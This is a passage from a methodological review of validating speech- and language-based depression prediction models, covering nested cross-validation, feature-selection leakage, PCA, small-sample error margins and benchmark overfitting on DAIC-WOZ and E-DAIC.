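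Vabalas and colleagues also tried nesting only some of the steps, and found that most of the bias came from selecting features outside the folds. When only the tuning used the test data, accuracy was close to 50%, though a support vector machine still beat chance at 56% of the sample sizes, compared with 2% for a logistic regression. Varma and Simon found a larger bias, perhaps partly because they searched a much wider range of support vector machine settings on only 40 samples. When Vabalas and colleagues widened the range of settings, the bias grew for the support vector machine but not for the logistic regression.

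*Toward Generalizable Machine Learning Models in Speech, Language, and Hearing Sciences* (Ghasemzadeh, Hillman and Mehta, 2024) is the comparison of validation methods closest to this field. It used clinical data and simulations to test a single held-out test set, ten-fold cross-validation, a three-way split into training, validation and test data, and nested ten-fold cross-validation. Nested cross-validation gave an unbiased estimate of accuracy and the highest statistical power, meaning the best chance of detecting a real effect. A study with a single held-out set could need 50% more participants to reach the same power. Nesting also made the final model up to four times as likely to include the features that were truly predictive.

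Ghasemzadeh and colleagues report that single held-out sets led to overestimates of accuracy, while Vabalas and colleagues found such sets unbiased. Both can be right, because estimates from a small test set are correct on average but very noisy. If only the studies with impressive results get attention, the estimates people read about will be the ones that came out high by chance.

The size of the bias varies across real datasets. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, which diagnosed a congenital heart defect from scans, reported an AUC of 0.829 from its original single split. Repeated cross-validation without nesting gave 0.811, and nesting the choice of model components and threshold gave 0.787. That last figure may still be too high, because the study left two earlier choices outside the inner loop. In *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker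 Cancer Classification*, which used blood chemistry, nesting the feature selection lowered the AUC only from 0.910 to 0.901.

*RobustModelMaker* (2026), which introduces a modelling tool built on nested cross-validation, cites evidence that this inflation of performance estimates grows with the number of configurations searched and is most severe with samples in the low hundreds. The depression speech datasets DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC are both in that range.

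### What the estimate describes

The nested MAE estimates how well models built by the same procedure predict depression severity in new people. In the example, the five outer folds produce five models, possibly with different configurations, and nobody will use them on patients. To get a model for use, the researcher runs the inner procedure again on everyone, which takes another 60 fits to choose a configuration and one to fit it. The nested MAE does not measure the error of this final model, which no one has tested. The same holds for ordinary cross-validation, as *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* points out. Once the final model has used all the data, no independent data remain to test it.

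If the selected configuration varies widely across outer folds, the final choice is partly arbitrary, though this doesn't bias the performance estimate. The heart-scan study selected 11 of its 15 possible combinations of components at least once across 50 outer folds.

The outer models also train on fewer people than the final one will, so their error is usually a little higher. Leave-one-out testing almost removes this gap. Hajduska-Dér, Kiss and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *The applicability of the Beck Depression Inventory and Hamilton Depression Scale*. They used recordings of 144 women and 74 men in Hungary, nearly half of them healthy, who had filled in the BDI questionnaire.

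Every participant read the same short tale aloud, so this study concerns the sound of speech, not its wording. The researchers trained separate models for women and men on up to 20 of 286 acoustic features, and tuned two settings over 225 combinations. They reported the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight than the MAE does because it squares errors before averaging them.

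| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nested leave-one-out, RMSE | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Nested five-fold, RMSE | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| Standard deviation of BDI scores | 13.7 | 11.7 |

Leave-one-out gave an error 0.3 to 0.5 points (about 4%) lower than five-fold cross-validation. Hajduska-Dér and colleagues attribute this to the larger training sets (143 women instead of about 115) and to tuning that overfits more easily on fewer people. Part of the difference may be chance, since they report only one five-fold result for each group. Always predicting the mean gives an RMSE roughly equal to the standard deviation, so the leave-one-out figures correspond to an R² of about 0.30 for women and 0.53 for men. The more cautious five-fold figures give about 0.23 and 0.50. In both designs, the models beat the baseline but did much worse for women than for men.

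The small gain required much more computation. For each feature set, a full nested leave-one-out search over 225 combinations for 144 women takes about 4.6 million model fits, compared with 5,630 for nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds.

Researchers often calculate a confidence interval for a cross-validated score as if the folds were separate experiments, even though each person is in the training data for some folds and the test data for another. *Cross-validation* (2021) shows that the resulting intervals are too narrow and, in difficult cases, miss the true error two to three times as often as they should. It proposes a method for correcting the width of the interval, which is also called nested cross-validation but is a different procedure from the usual one.

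### What nesting cannot detect

Nesting corrects for choices the procedure makes inside the loops, but not for problems in the data, which affect the inner and outer folds alike. If recordings of one person appear on both sides of every split, the nested score is as inflated as an ordinary one. If the transcripts contain the answers to the questionnaire, the model can use them in the outer fold too. Nesting also cannot correct inaccurate labels, so a model that learns to reproduce people's tendency to play down symptoms will look accurate in both loops.

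The estimate also applies only to the mix of people in the sample. Hajduska-Dér and colleagues had clinician ratings for 43 participants, of whom 36 were depressed. The nested predictions correlated with BDI scores at 0.19 among these 43 and at 0.63 among the other 175, who ranged from healthy to severely depressed. The same procedure produced both sets of predictions, and a reader could not infer the difference from the overall correlation of 0.61.

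Choices made after the outer loop has finished are harder to spot. A researcher runs a nested analysis, gets a disappointing score, changes the features and runs it again. After several rounds, the outer folds have become part of the tuning, and the best outer score has the bias that nesting was supposed to remove. Researchers made such choices in a German study of voice diaries.

Hajduska-Dér and colleagues may also have used outer-loop errors to choose the number of features in their Hungarian study, since they write that the "best results" came with five features for both women and men. They then replaced the BDI scores of 43 participants with clinician ratings converted to the same scale. The best number of features became nine for women and seven for men, and the overall error, now measured against the new scores, fell from 9.9 to 8.2. They credit the clinicians' ratings, which may explain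 part of the drop, but the error fell just as much among the 175 people whose scores had not changed. Choosing the number of features again by outer-loop results could account for some of the improvement.

Researchers can fix this by choosing the number of features in the inner loop, along with the other settings. They can choose between several procedures the same way.

### When nesting is unnecessary

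The best-known case against nesting is *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018). Cawley had warned about tuning bias eight years earlier. For each of 115 datasets, Wainer and Cawley chose the best of 12 learning algorithms twice, once with nested cross-validation and once with "flat" cross-validation, which uses a single loop both to tune the settings and to score the result. They then tested the chosen algorithms on held-back data.

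Flat and nested cross-validation picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, against 8% by chance. When the choice was between the three strongest algorithms, the two methods agreed 71% of the time. When they disagreed, their choices typically differed in accuracy on the held-back data by less than the error in predicting that accuracy. Wainer and Cawley conclude that someone who only wants a good classifier can usually skip the extra computation that nested cross-validation requires.

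Their result is about choosing a model. They accept that the flat estimate of accuracy is too high, but this doesn't affect the choice as long as the estimate is too high by a similar amount for every candidate. A clinician who wants to know how far a predicted depression score may be from the truth needs the estimate itself to be accurate. So does a researcher who wants to know whether a model beats the mean-prediction baseline, because the baseline has no tuning bias to offset the model's.

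Wainer and Cawley tested only algorithms with one to three settings, and none of their datasets came from text, so their claim may not apply to transcripts. Gradient boosting, which had three settings, ranked first of the 12 algorithms by the flat estimates but third by the nested ones, possibly because it had more room to overfit. Wainer and Cawley are less confident about comparisons between algorithms with very different numbers of settings, and mention deep networks as an example.

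Flat cross-validation can be unsafe even for a model with only one setting, such as Varma and Simon's shrunken centroids. The risk depends on how noisy the estimates are and how differently the candidate models behave. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, states that the bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. A penalised regression on fixed embeddings, with five penalty strengths and 200 people, probably meets this condition. If the researchers fixed everything in advance, including the penalty, there is no tuning to nest, and ordinary cross-validation split by person is enough.

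Computing time is a better objection for large models. Fitting 305 regressions on stored embeddings takes little time on a laptop, but fine-tuning a large language model 305 times would take far more computation. The number of fits also grows quickly with the number of settings searched. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, five settings with four values each make 1,024 configurations, which require 51,210 fits with ten outer and five inner folds. Trying 100 random configurations instead requires 5,010. For neural networks that take a lot of computation to train, they accept a single split by person into training, validation and test sets.

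A single split is the main alternative to nesting. The researcher sets some people aside at the start, makes every choice using the others, freezes the model, and tests it once on the people set aside. Unlike nesting, this tests the actual model that would go into use. Someone else can also keep the test data, which makes it much harder for the developers to peek, whereas a researcher can rerun a nested analysis repeatedly and readers cannot tell.

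The disadvantage of a locked test set is its small size. With the same assumptions as before, the noise in the MAE is about 0.6 points for the 38 DAIC-WOZ test participants, so a model with a true error of 4.5 could easily appear no better than a baseline of 5.0. A nested analysis tests all 189 people, which reduces the noise to about 0.3, or somewhat more because the folds overlap. Nesting is therefore the better use of a small dataset, and a locked test set becomes worthwhile once researchers can set aside a few hundred people for it.

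Baygin and colleagues also say that if researchers change the model because of its result on a locked test set, the set has become development data and they need a new one. The same thing can happen across a whole field. Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* that repeated experiments on the same test data can gradually fit models to it, even if nobody trains on it directly.

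## Feature selection and dimensionality reduction

Vabalas and colleagues found that most of the bias in their simulations came from choosing features on the full dataset. Depression researchers usually have to choose features, because software extracts far more variables from a recording than a study has people. For *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, Min, Yeum and colleagues (2025) recorded interviews with 92 patients in Seoul and extracted 105 word-category measures and 6,373 acoustic measures from each. The acoustic measures summarise how signals such as pitch and loudness vary over a recording. A transcript's embedding can add thousands more variables.

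### More variables than people

An ordinary regression gives a weight to every variable, even those unrelated to depression. If a researcher fits one to 100 people using 50 variables that are random noise, R² on those people will average 50/99, or about 0.5. On new people, the squared errors will be about twice those from always predicting the mean, so R² will be about −1. With 99 variables, the regression fits all 100 scores exactly and predicts new people's scores even less accurately.

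Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021), in *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, explain how adding variables leaves gaps in a study's data. They imagine a model that detects cognitive impairment from two measures of speech, variety of vocabulary and density of information. If each is either high or low, there are four kinds of speaker, and a small study can include some of each. Twenty such measures make more than a million kinds, and the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews would cover almost none of them. Two models can then make the same predictions for everyone in the study but different predictions for a patient of a kind the study didn't include. A linear model reduces the problem by assuming that a given change in a variable always has the same effect. Berisha and colleagues note that the sample it needs grows only in proportion to the number of variables, provided the true relationship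 is also linear.

### Selection, compression and penalties

Feature selection keeps some variables and drops the rest. It is supervised if it uses the depression scores, for example by keeping the variables that correlate most strongly with the PHQ-8. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) kept variables with a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.30. This left 64 of 88 acoustic measures, 18 of 51 measures of wording, and a single emotion measure, valence (how pleasant the speaker's emotion seems). The average of sensitivity and specificity was 79% for a model using valence alone, against 73% for the best acoustic model without selection.

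Dimensionality reduction combines variables into fewer new ones. The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA), does not use the depression scores. It finds the weighted sum of the variables that varies most across people, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If two standardised variables, such as the rates of negative and sad words, correlate at 0.8, their first component is their sum divided by √2. Keeping only this component halves the number of variables and keeps 90% of their total variance.

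For a person with variables x, the component scores are

z = (x − μ)W

where μ holds the average of each variable and W holds the weights, which statisticians call loadings. With 151 people in the training data, PCA can produce at most 150 components, however long the embedding is. The risk is that the largest differences between transcripts may come from subject matter or talkativeness. A component that varies little may be the one that tracks depression, and PCA would drop it.

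Penalised regression keeps all the variables but discourages large weights. The elastic net chooses the weights b that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ[α Σ|b| + (1 − α) Σb²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α its type. With α = 0 this is ridge regression, and with α = 1 it is the lasso. If the variables are standardised and uncorrelated, ridge shrinks every weight by the same proportion, while the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. Suppose the unpenalised weights are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and λ equals the number of people. Ridge gives 1.0, 0.4 and 0.15, and the lasso gives 1.5, 0.3 and 0. The lasso has therefore dropped the third variable, which makes it a form of supervised selection.

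### Finding skill in noise

Suppose a researcher has 251 people and 6,373 features, and none of the features is related to depression. About 64 of them (1%) will still correlate with the depression scores at p below 0.01. With 251 people, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.063, so a feature passes that test if its correlation is stronger than about 0.16. If the features are independent, the 64 correlations that pass will average about 0.18 in absolute value, and the strongest will be about 0.25.

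These correlations are weak individually but add up. Suppose the researcher gives the 64 features equal weight, and reverses those that fall as depression rises. The combined score will correlate with the questionnaire at

(64 × 0.18) / √(64 + 64 × 63 × 0.18²) ≈ 0.83

Cross-validation will not expose the error if the researcher chose the features beforehand using data from all 251 participants. The model might learn from 201 of them that a certain measure of pitch rises with depression. That measure will usually rise with depression among the other 50 too, because the researcher picked it for doing so across the whole sample. The reported correlation will be about 0.83, although the true correlation in new people will be zero. Real acoustic features overlap, so their chance correlations would inflate the result less.

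Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, ran a similar test on 6,424 simulated features, some of which differed slightly between two groups. They copied the selection method of a study that had predicted patients' response to an antidepressant from brain recordings. The method drew 80% of the sample at random 100 times and kept the features that passed a t-test in most of the draws. Together the draws include everyone, so the repeated sampling does not keep test participants out of feature selection.

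When Shim and colleagues selected 44 features this way before cross-validating, a support vector machine classified 83% of cases correctly. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, keeping between 42 and 61 features, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. A stricter rule that kept about a dozen features gave 78% when applied before cross-validation and 68% when applied inside each fold. Data leakage from selecting features before cross-validation would therefore have led a researcher to choose the looser rule, which gave the worse model.

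Data leakage inflates measured performance most when the features have little real relationship to the outcome. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted three characteristics of young people from brain scans, keeping 5% of the features each time.

| Predicted characteristic | r, selection inside folds | r, selection on everyone |
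|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |

In Rosenblatt and colleagues' study, the correct analysis could not predict attention problems, while the leaky one gave an R² of 0.22, which many researchers would publish. Leakage inflated results least in the one of their four datasets that had nearly 8,000 people. Speech studies of depression tend to have small samples and weak associations, the conditions in which leakage inflates results most.

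Correcting the p-values for the number of tests only partly solves the problem. On pure noise, a correction will usually leave no features to select. In real data, the weak associations that pass tend to be the ones that chance has exaggerated in that sample, so the researcher still has to repeat the selection inside the folds. Min and colleagues found that 1,709 of their 6,373 acoustic features were significantly associated with severity after correction. They split the folds by patient and gave their classifiers every feature, not just the significant ones, so this selection could not inflate the AUC of 0.76 they report for detecting moderate to severe depression.

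When a paper predicts scores from "significant" features, it therefore matters whether those features were selected before or after the test participants were set aside. *Enhanced classification and severity prediction of major depressive disorder using acoustic features* reports a correlation of 0.69 with Hamilton scores from a neural network that used 331 such features. The reported p-value implies a sample of only about 50 people. Selecting 331 features on those same people could produce a correlation that large from noise, which selecting them on other people would prevent.

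### The correct order inside each fold

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, give an order of steps that keeps the test people out of the model, and apply it even to steps that ignore the outcome, such as rescaling. For a penalised regression on selected or compressed features, the order is:

```
for each fold:
    training = everyone outside this fold
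    compute each feature's mean and standard deviation on training
    select features, or compute the PCA loadings, on training
    fit the penalised regression on training
    apply the stored means, feature list or loadings,
        and weights to the people in this fold
```

Researchers sometimes standardise or compress the test set separately. A clinic sees one patient at a time, and nobody can compute a standard deviation or a principal component from one person. Applying the stored training values to the test set makes the test match clinical use.

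Fixing the list of features before the study avoids the problem. Hartnagel and colleagues, for example, used speech rate and a standard set of 88 acoustic measures that other researchers had compiled to make studies comparable. Choosing features from earlier publications is equally safe if those publications used data from other people. However, a fixed list may omit features that are informative in a new setting.

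### Can PCA be fitted on everyone?

PCA does not use the depression scores, so it can't pick out variables that match the scores of people in the test set by chance. For this reason, many statisticians have considered it safe to run steps like this before splitting the data. Moscovich and Rosset quote this view from a standard textbook. They also reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation and found that seven had first processed the whole dataset without using the outcome.

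Some information still leaks, because the test participants' transcripts help determine the components. With few people and many variables, one unusual speaker can pull a component towards their own way of talking. The components then represent that speaker better than they would a new patient, whose transcript was not used to compute them.

Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, measured how much the estimated error falls when steps such as variable selection or PCA use everyone's data, including the test data. Their data were mostly gene-expression measurements, with thousands of variables and typically fewer than 100 people. Selecting 5 to 20 variables with a t-test on everyone cut the estimated error by 40 to 61% on average across four datasets. Fitting PCA on everyone cut it by 0 to 11% on average across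 20 datasets, but by over 20% in several of them.

Part of that difference may come from sample size rather than leakage, since a PCA fitted on everyone uses data from more people than one fitted inside a fold. The gap tended to shrink as the number of folds rose from three to ten, which is consistent with this explanation because more folds leave more people in each training set. However, the measure that Hornung and colleagues used counts any increase in the estimated error as zero, so it could not detect a leak that made a model look worse.

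In simulations, Moscovich and Rosset kept the features that varied most across the whole dataset and then fitted a regression. Because the test cases influenced which features were kept, information leaked from them into training. The cross-validated error was higher than the true error in every setting, probably because extreme values in the test cases make a feature more likely to be kept, and a regression makes its largest errors on extreme values. With 20 to 25 training cases, the model looked worse than the baseline when it was actually better, so a researcher would have wrongly discarded it. The bias increased with the number of features and disappeared as the number of cases grew.

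With a few hundred transcripts and a few components, fitting PCA on all participants, including those in the test fold, will probably change the result little. But refitting it on the training data in each fold takes seconds, so there is no good reason to take the risk. PCA doesn't need depression scores, so a researcher can also fit it on transcripts from people outside the study.

### How many embedding dimensions a sample supports

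Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*, tested how far to compress an embedding. The language model RoBERTa represents a text as 768 numbers, which they reduced with PCA to between 16 and 512 components. They drew random training samples of different sizes, fitted ridge or logistic regressions, and tested them on separate people. For each sample size, they looked for the smallest number of components that performed about as well as the best.

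| People in training | Mental health (2 tasks) | Personality (2 tasks) | Age and gender (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 22 | 16 | 128 |
| 200 | 45 | 32 | 512 |
| 500 | 64 | 64 | 768 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 90 | 768 |

Where two tasks needed different numbers, the table gives a value in between, so 22 means one task needed 16 and the other 32. By this guide, the DAIC-WOZ training folds of about 150 people would support roughly 30 components, or about 4% of the embedding. Age and gender are more strongly reflected in language, and a model can use many more dimensions to predict them.

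Ganesan and colleagues' figures are only a rough guide for depression interviews, because their two mental-health tasks were predicting 11-year-olds' social adjustment from school essays and suicide risk from Reddit posts. They also counted any result within the confidence interval of the best as equally good, which favours small numbers of components in small samples, where results vary more. The smallest number they tried was 16, so fewer might have been enough for 50 people.

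Fitting PCA to more text improved predictions when the regression had few training examples. With 100 essays for the regression, predictions correlated with social adjustment at 0.47 when PCA was fitted to all of the roughly 9,200 training essays, and at 0.41 when it was fitted to 500. With 500 essays for the regression, the difference almost vanished. A small depression study could similarly benefit from fitting PCA to a large collection of ordinary conversations. Adapting the language model to the task gave worse results than using its fixed embeddings. With 100 people, the score for predicting gender was 0.54 after adaptation and 0.63 without it.

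Long embeddings can still predict depression severity better than short lists of hand-made features. *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark* analysed voice diaries from 284 German speakers and found that models using sentence embeddings predicted BDI scores better than those using word-based or acoustic features. Dimensionality reduction and regularisation let a small study use an embedding without fitting hundreds of unconstrained weights, but they can't add information that the sample lacks.

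### What careful testing leaves

*A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* (O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues, 2025) tested word counts under unusually careful conditions. All 218 participants were Australian adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety at screening. Over nine weeks, they provided eight kinds of text, including copies of sent text messages, imagined social media posts, emotion diaries and a letter from an imaginary holiday. The researchers randomised the task order and asked participants to complete the PHQ-9 every fortnight. All the language was written, so the trial did not test speech.

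One study counted words in 113 LIWC categories and compared elastic nets, random forests and support vector machines in nested cross-validation with ten outer and ten inner folds. A random forest performed best on all the texts combined. Its predictions for people in the outer folds correlated with their PHQ-9 scores at 0.28 and explained 8% of the variance, with a mean absolute error of 3.89 points. Models using text from a single task had correlations of 0.18 to 0.28, even though most of them also had information such as age and medication.

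The 8% is the squared correlation, which ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so R² could be lower. The model's root mean squared error was 4.9 points, while the standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores at the start of the trial was 4.1. Scores may have spread out later as some people improved, but the comparison suggests the model did little better than always predicting the mean.

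The trial probably understates how much language can reveal about depression severity. Everyone in it had symptoms, which narrowed the range of scores, and LIWC ignores word order and context. A shortage of text is a weaker explanation, because participants who completed every task typically wrote about 1,800 words, while interviews in the study by Min and colleagues averaged 1,063 spoken words.

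### Are the selected features markers of depression?

Researchers often present the features a model keeps as markers of depression. That claim depends on whether another sample would yield the same features. O'Dea and colleagues could check this because each participant wrote four social media posts. Three word categories correlated significantly with PHQ-9 scores in the combined posts, but the correlations varied from post to post.

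| Word category | All posts | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| "We" and "us" | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.09 |

No single-post correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. Five of the eight tasks had no significant categories, and the other three each had a different list. Positive tone had the strongest correlation in the combined texts (−0.32) but was not significant in any single task. First-person singular pronouns such as "I", which earlier meta-analyses had linked to depression, were not on any of the lists.

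The differences in the markers' correlations across repeated posts could be sampling error around a weak but stable association. With about 200 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so a constant true correlation of 0.13 would often produce estimates anywhere from 0.05 to 0.22. Combining posts averages out some of the noise in word use, which would explain why the combined correlations are higher. O'Dea and colleagues conclude instead that the markers shift with context, which may be true of the differences between tasks.

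Selection is also unstable when features overlap. If two measures of pitch are almost identical, the lasso may select one in one fold and the other in the next, with little effect on the predictions. Shim and colleagues tested their method on brain recordings from 58 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 healthy people. On average, fewer than 30% of the features the method selected within a fold were also selected from the full sample, although the two samples differed by only a tenth of the people.

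Leakage changes a model's weights, which are used to explain its predictions, as well as its accuracy. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared the weights of models with leaky and correct feature selection. The weights typically correlated at between 0.39 and 0.72, depending on the dataset and the characteristic predicted. When predicting age, the two kinds of model were almost equally accurate, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee that the weights are meaningful.

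*A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) counts how often each acoustic feature appears across 12 models, which combine three learning algorithms with four feature-selection methods. The recurring features include response timing, variation in pitch and voice quality. The paper concludes that its best-performing set is highly interpretable, partly because the set fits earlier findings on depressed speech. Agreement between methods is weak evidence because all 12 models can fit the same chance correlation in the sample. Finding the same features in samples of different people would be stronger evidence.

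Even a stable feature may be hard to interpret. In the study by Min and colleagues, the acoustic feature with the strongest association measures how predictably the sound changes in one narrow frequency band. A clinician can't listen for that, and it might reflect medication or the microphone as easily as mood. Min and colleagues reduced both risks by adjusting for antipsychotic dose and recording everyone in a standard room with the same model of recorder. Researchers who want to call such a feature a marker should also report how often it survives selection across the outer folds, then test it alone in new people.

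## Small samples, shared benchmarks and selective publication

Even if a study keeps its test participants out of every modelling step, it can overstate its model's accuracy, because a small test set may happen to contain people whose scores are easy to predict. Many published results on depression severity come from test sets of about 50 interviews.

### The margin of error around an MAE

The MAE is an average, so its uncertainty depends on how much the individual errors vary. For n test people, its standard error is

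SE = √(RMSE² − MAE²) / √n

The top of the fraction is the standard deviation of the absolute errors, which a reader can calculate from the MAE and RMSE that many papers report. If a paper gives no RMSE and the errors are roughly normal, this standard deviation is about 0.76 × MAE. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the MAE to 1.96 above it.

In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, Lee, Han and Woo (2026) had Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 rate each DAIC-WOZ transcript from 0 to 10 on 23 questions. The questions covered, for example, how much the participant expresses trouble sleeping and how negative their sentiment is. A linear regression fitted on 140 interviews then predicted PHQ-8 scores from the ratings. Its MAE was 2.91 on 46 other DAIC-WOZ interviews and 2.86 on the 86 interviews that E-DAIC adds.

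In *Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models*, Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2024) report an apparently low MAE of 2.85 on the E-DAIC development set, which researchers use for tuning, after dropping 21 of its 56 recordings for poor sound. On the test set, they dropped 31 of 56 recordings, and the MAE was 3.86 on the remaining 25, compared with 4.22 on all 56. A clinic that rejected poor recordings in the same way would have no score for more than half of the people in this test set.

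| Result | People | MAE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, DAIC-WOZ test set | 46 | 2.91 | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, added E-DAIC interviews | 86 | 2.86 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, E-DAIC test set | 56 | 3.07 | 2.5 to 3.7 |
| Sadeghi and colleagues, development set, good audio | 35 | 2.85 | 1.9 to 3.8 |
| Sadeghi and colleagues, test set, good audio | 25 | 3.86 | 2.8 to 4.9 |
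| Sadeghi and colleagues, whole test set | 56 | 4.22 | 3.5 to 5.0 |

The intervals for Lee and colleagues' results assume normal errors, and the others use the published RMSEs. Even the 4.22 may be too optimistic, because Sadeghi and colleagues chose their prompts by test-set MAE.

These margins make it hard to rank models. Lee and colleagues compare their 2.91 with 3.46 for the best earlier text model they list. Two models tested on the same people tend to make large errors on the same ones, so the gap between the models is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. The gap of 0.55 points has a standard error of about 0.36 if the models' absolute errors correlate at 0.5, so chance could explain it, but about 0.23 if they correlate at 0.8, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Settling this would take both models' predictions for each person.

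The gap between the model and an uninformative one is much clearer. When Lee and colleagues replaced the 23 questions with ten on topics such as politics, music and food, the MAE rose to 5.12 on DAIC-WOZ and 5.45 on E-DAIC. Llama's ratings therefore contain information about PHQ-8 scores, though some of it may come from the interviewer's questions about symptoms.

### Reruns and rewordings

The intervals in the table account only for chance differences in who was in the test set. Results also change when researchers rerun a language model or reword its prompt. Lee and colleagues tested several variations using the same interviews.

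| Version | MAE, DAIC-WOZ (46) | MAE, E-DAIC (86) |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, most likely answer each time | 2.91 | 2.86 |
| Answers sampled at random, ten runs | 2.85 to 3.45 | 2.98 to 3.59 |
| Reworded prompt | 3.22 | 3.31 |
| Language model fine-tuned on medical text | 2.59 | 3.29 |
| Support vector regression instead of linear | 3.44 | 3.30 |
| One question about overall severity | 3.51 | 3.87 |

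On E-DAIC, the main version had a lower error than every alternative, including all ten runs with random sampling. Random sampling may really be worse, because it adds noise to the ratings. But rewording the prompt should not matter much, and it raised the error by 0.45 points. Someone who built a similar system with slightly different wording should probably expect an error nearer 3.3 than 2.86.

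The medical model had the lowest error on DAIC-WOZ but not on E-DAIC. If Lee and colleagues had picked their model by its DAIC-WOZ test score, they would have reported an error of 2.59, but the model's error was higher on the next 86 people.

### Is E-DAIC an independent population?

The 86 added interviews are with different people, so they are a fair test of whether the model memorised the DAIC-WOZ participants. The new participants were older on average than those in the training sample (46 against 38), and a smaller share were women (22% against 44%). Ellie, the virtual interviewer, was automated in the added interviews, whereas a hidden human controlled it in the training interviews.

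Almost everything else stayed the same, including the interview procedure, the language and the questionnaire. Lee and colleagues also re-transcribed the E-DAIC recordings with Whisper and had people correct the output, which a clinic would rarely do. So their result supports using the model on new people who go through the same interview, but it gives little evidence about how well the model would work with a different interview or in a different country.

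The change of interviewer may still affect accuracy. Sadeghi and colleagues got an MAE of 3.39 in nested cross-validation on the 219 training and development interviews. The resulting model had an MAE of 4.52 on the 56 test interviews, all led by the automatic version of Ellie. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that people may give the automatic interviewer less detailed answers.

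The nested cross-validation figure may also have been too low. Some of its features came from a language model that Sadeghi and colleagues had already fine-tuned on the training interviews' scores, and they do not describe refitting it within each fold. Lee and colleagues' model, which they trained only on human-controlled interviews, did nearly as well on those 56 interviews as on DAIC-WOZ.

The full E-DAIC corpus includes the DAIC-WOZ interviews, so a model trained on one corpus and tested on the other may be tested on speakers from its training data. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) lists a study that trained a model on E-DAIC and tested it on DAIC-WOZ. Unless the researchers removed the shared interviews, speaker leakage inflates the model's score.

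### How a field can overfit a shared test set

Fisher and colleagues reviewed 123 publications on detecting depression from language, which contributed 129 results. Of these, 73 used DAIC-WOZ or a related dataset. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 speech studies and found that 35 used DAIC-WOZ. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2026) included only ten studies, six of which used the same 275 people.

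Suppose 70 teams each build a model with a true MAE of 4.0, and each tests it once on the same 46 people. The standard error is about 0.45. If the teams' luck were independent, the best of the 70 results would average

4.0 − 0.45 × 2.38 ≈ 2.9

Because the teams test on the same people, their results are correlated, and at a correlation of 0.8 the best result averages about 3.5. The field's record is then half a point better than the true performance of any of its models, even though no team has broken a rule. Real models differ in quality, so a record of 2.9 probably reflects some skill as well as luck.

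Imitation makes this worse. When a new team adopts the published design with the best test score and improves on it, the test data have already influenced its work through the earlier papers, even if the team never touches those data before its own final test. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2025) cites theoretical work in which the error from reusing a test set grows as √(t/n), where t is the number of reuses and n is the size of the set. If all t models are fixed in advance, picking the best-scoring one inflates the result much more slowly as t grows, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of t. The faster rate describes unfavourable cases, and nobody has measured how close DAIC-WOZ research comes to it.

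Comparing one model's test score with another's development score is also misleading. Sadeghi and colleagues list Gong's model at 2.77 on the development set and 3.96 on the test set. Fisher and colleagues list another team's model at 3.34 without labelling it a development score, which Sadeghi and colleagues say it was.

### Accuracy that falls as samples grow

If small samples and selective reporting inflate published results, small studies should report higher accuracy than large ones. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, looked for this pattern in 77 publications that used speech to tell people with dementia or milder cognitive problems from healthy people. They took each study's best model and fitted a regression to 59 classifiers:

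accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size) − 0.09 (if the patients had a condition other than Alzheimer's disease)

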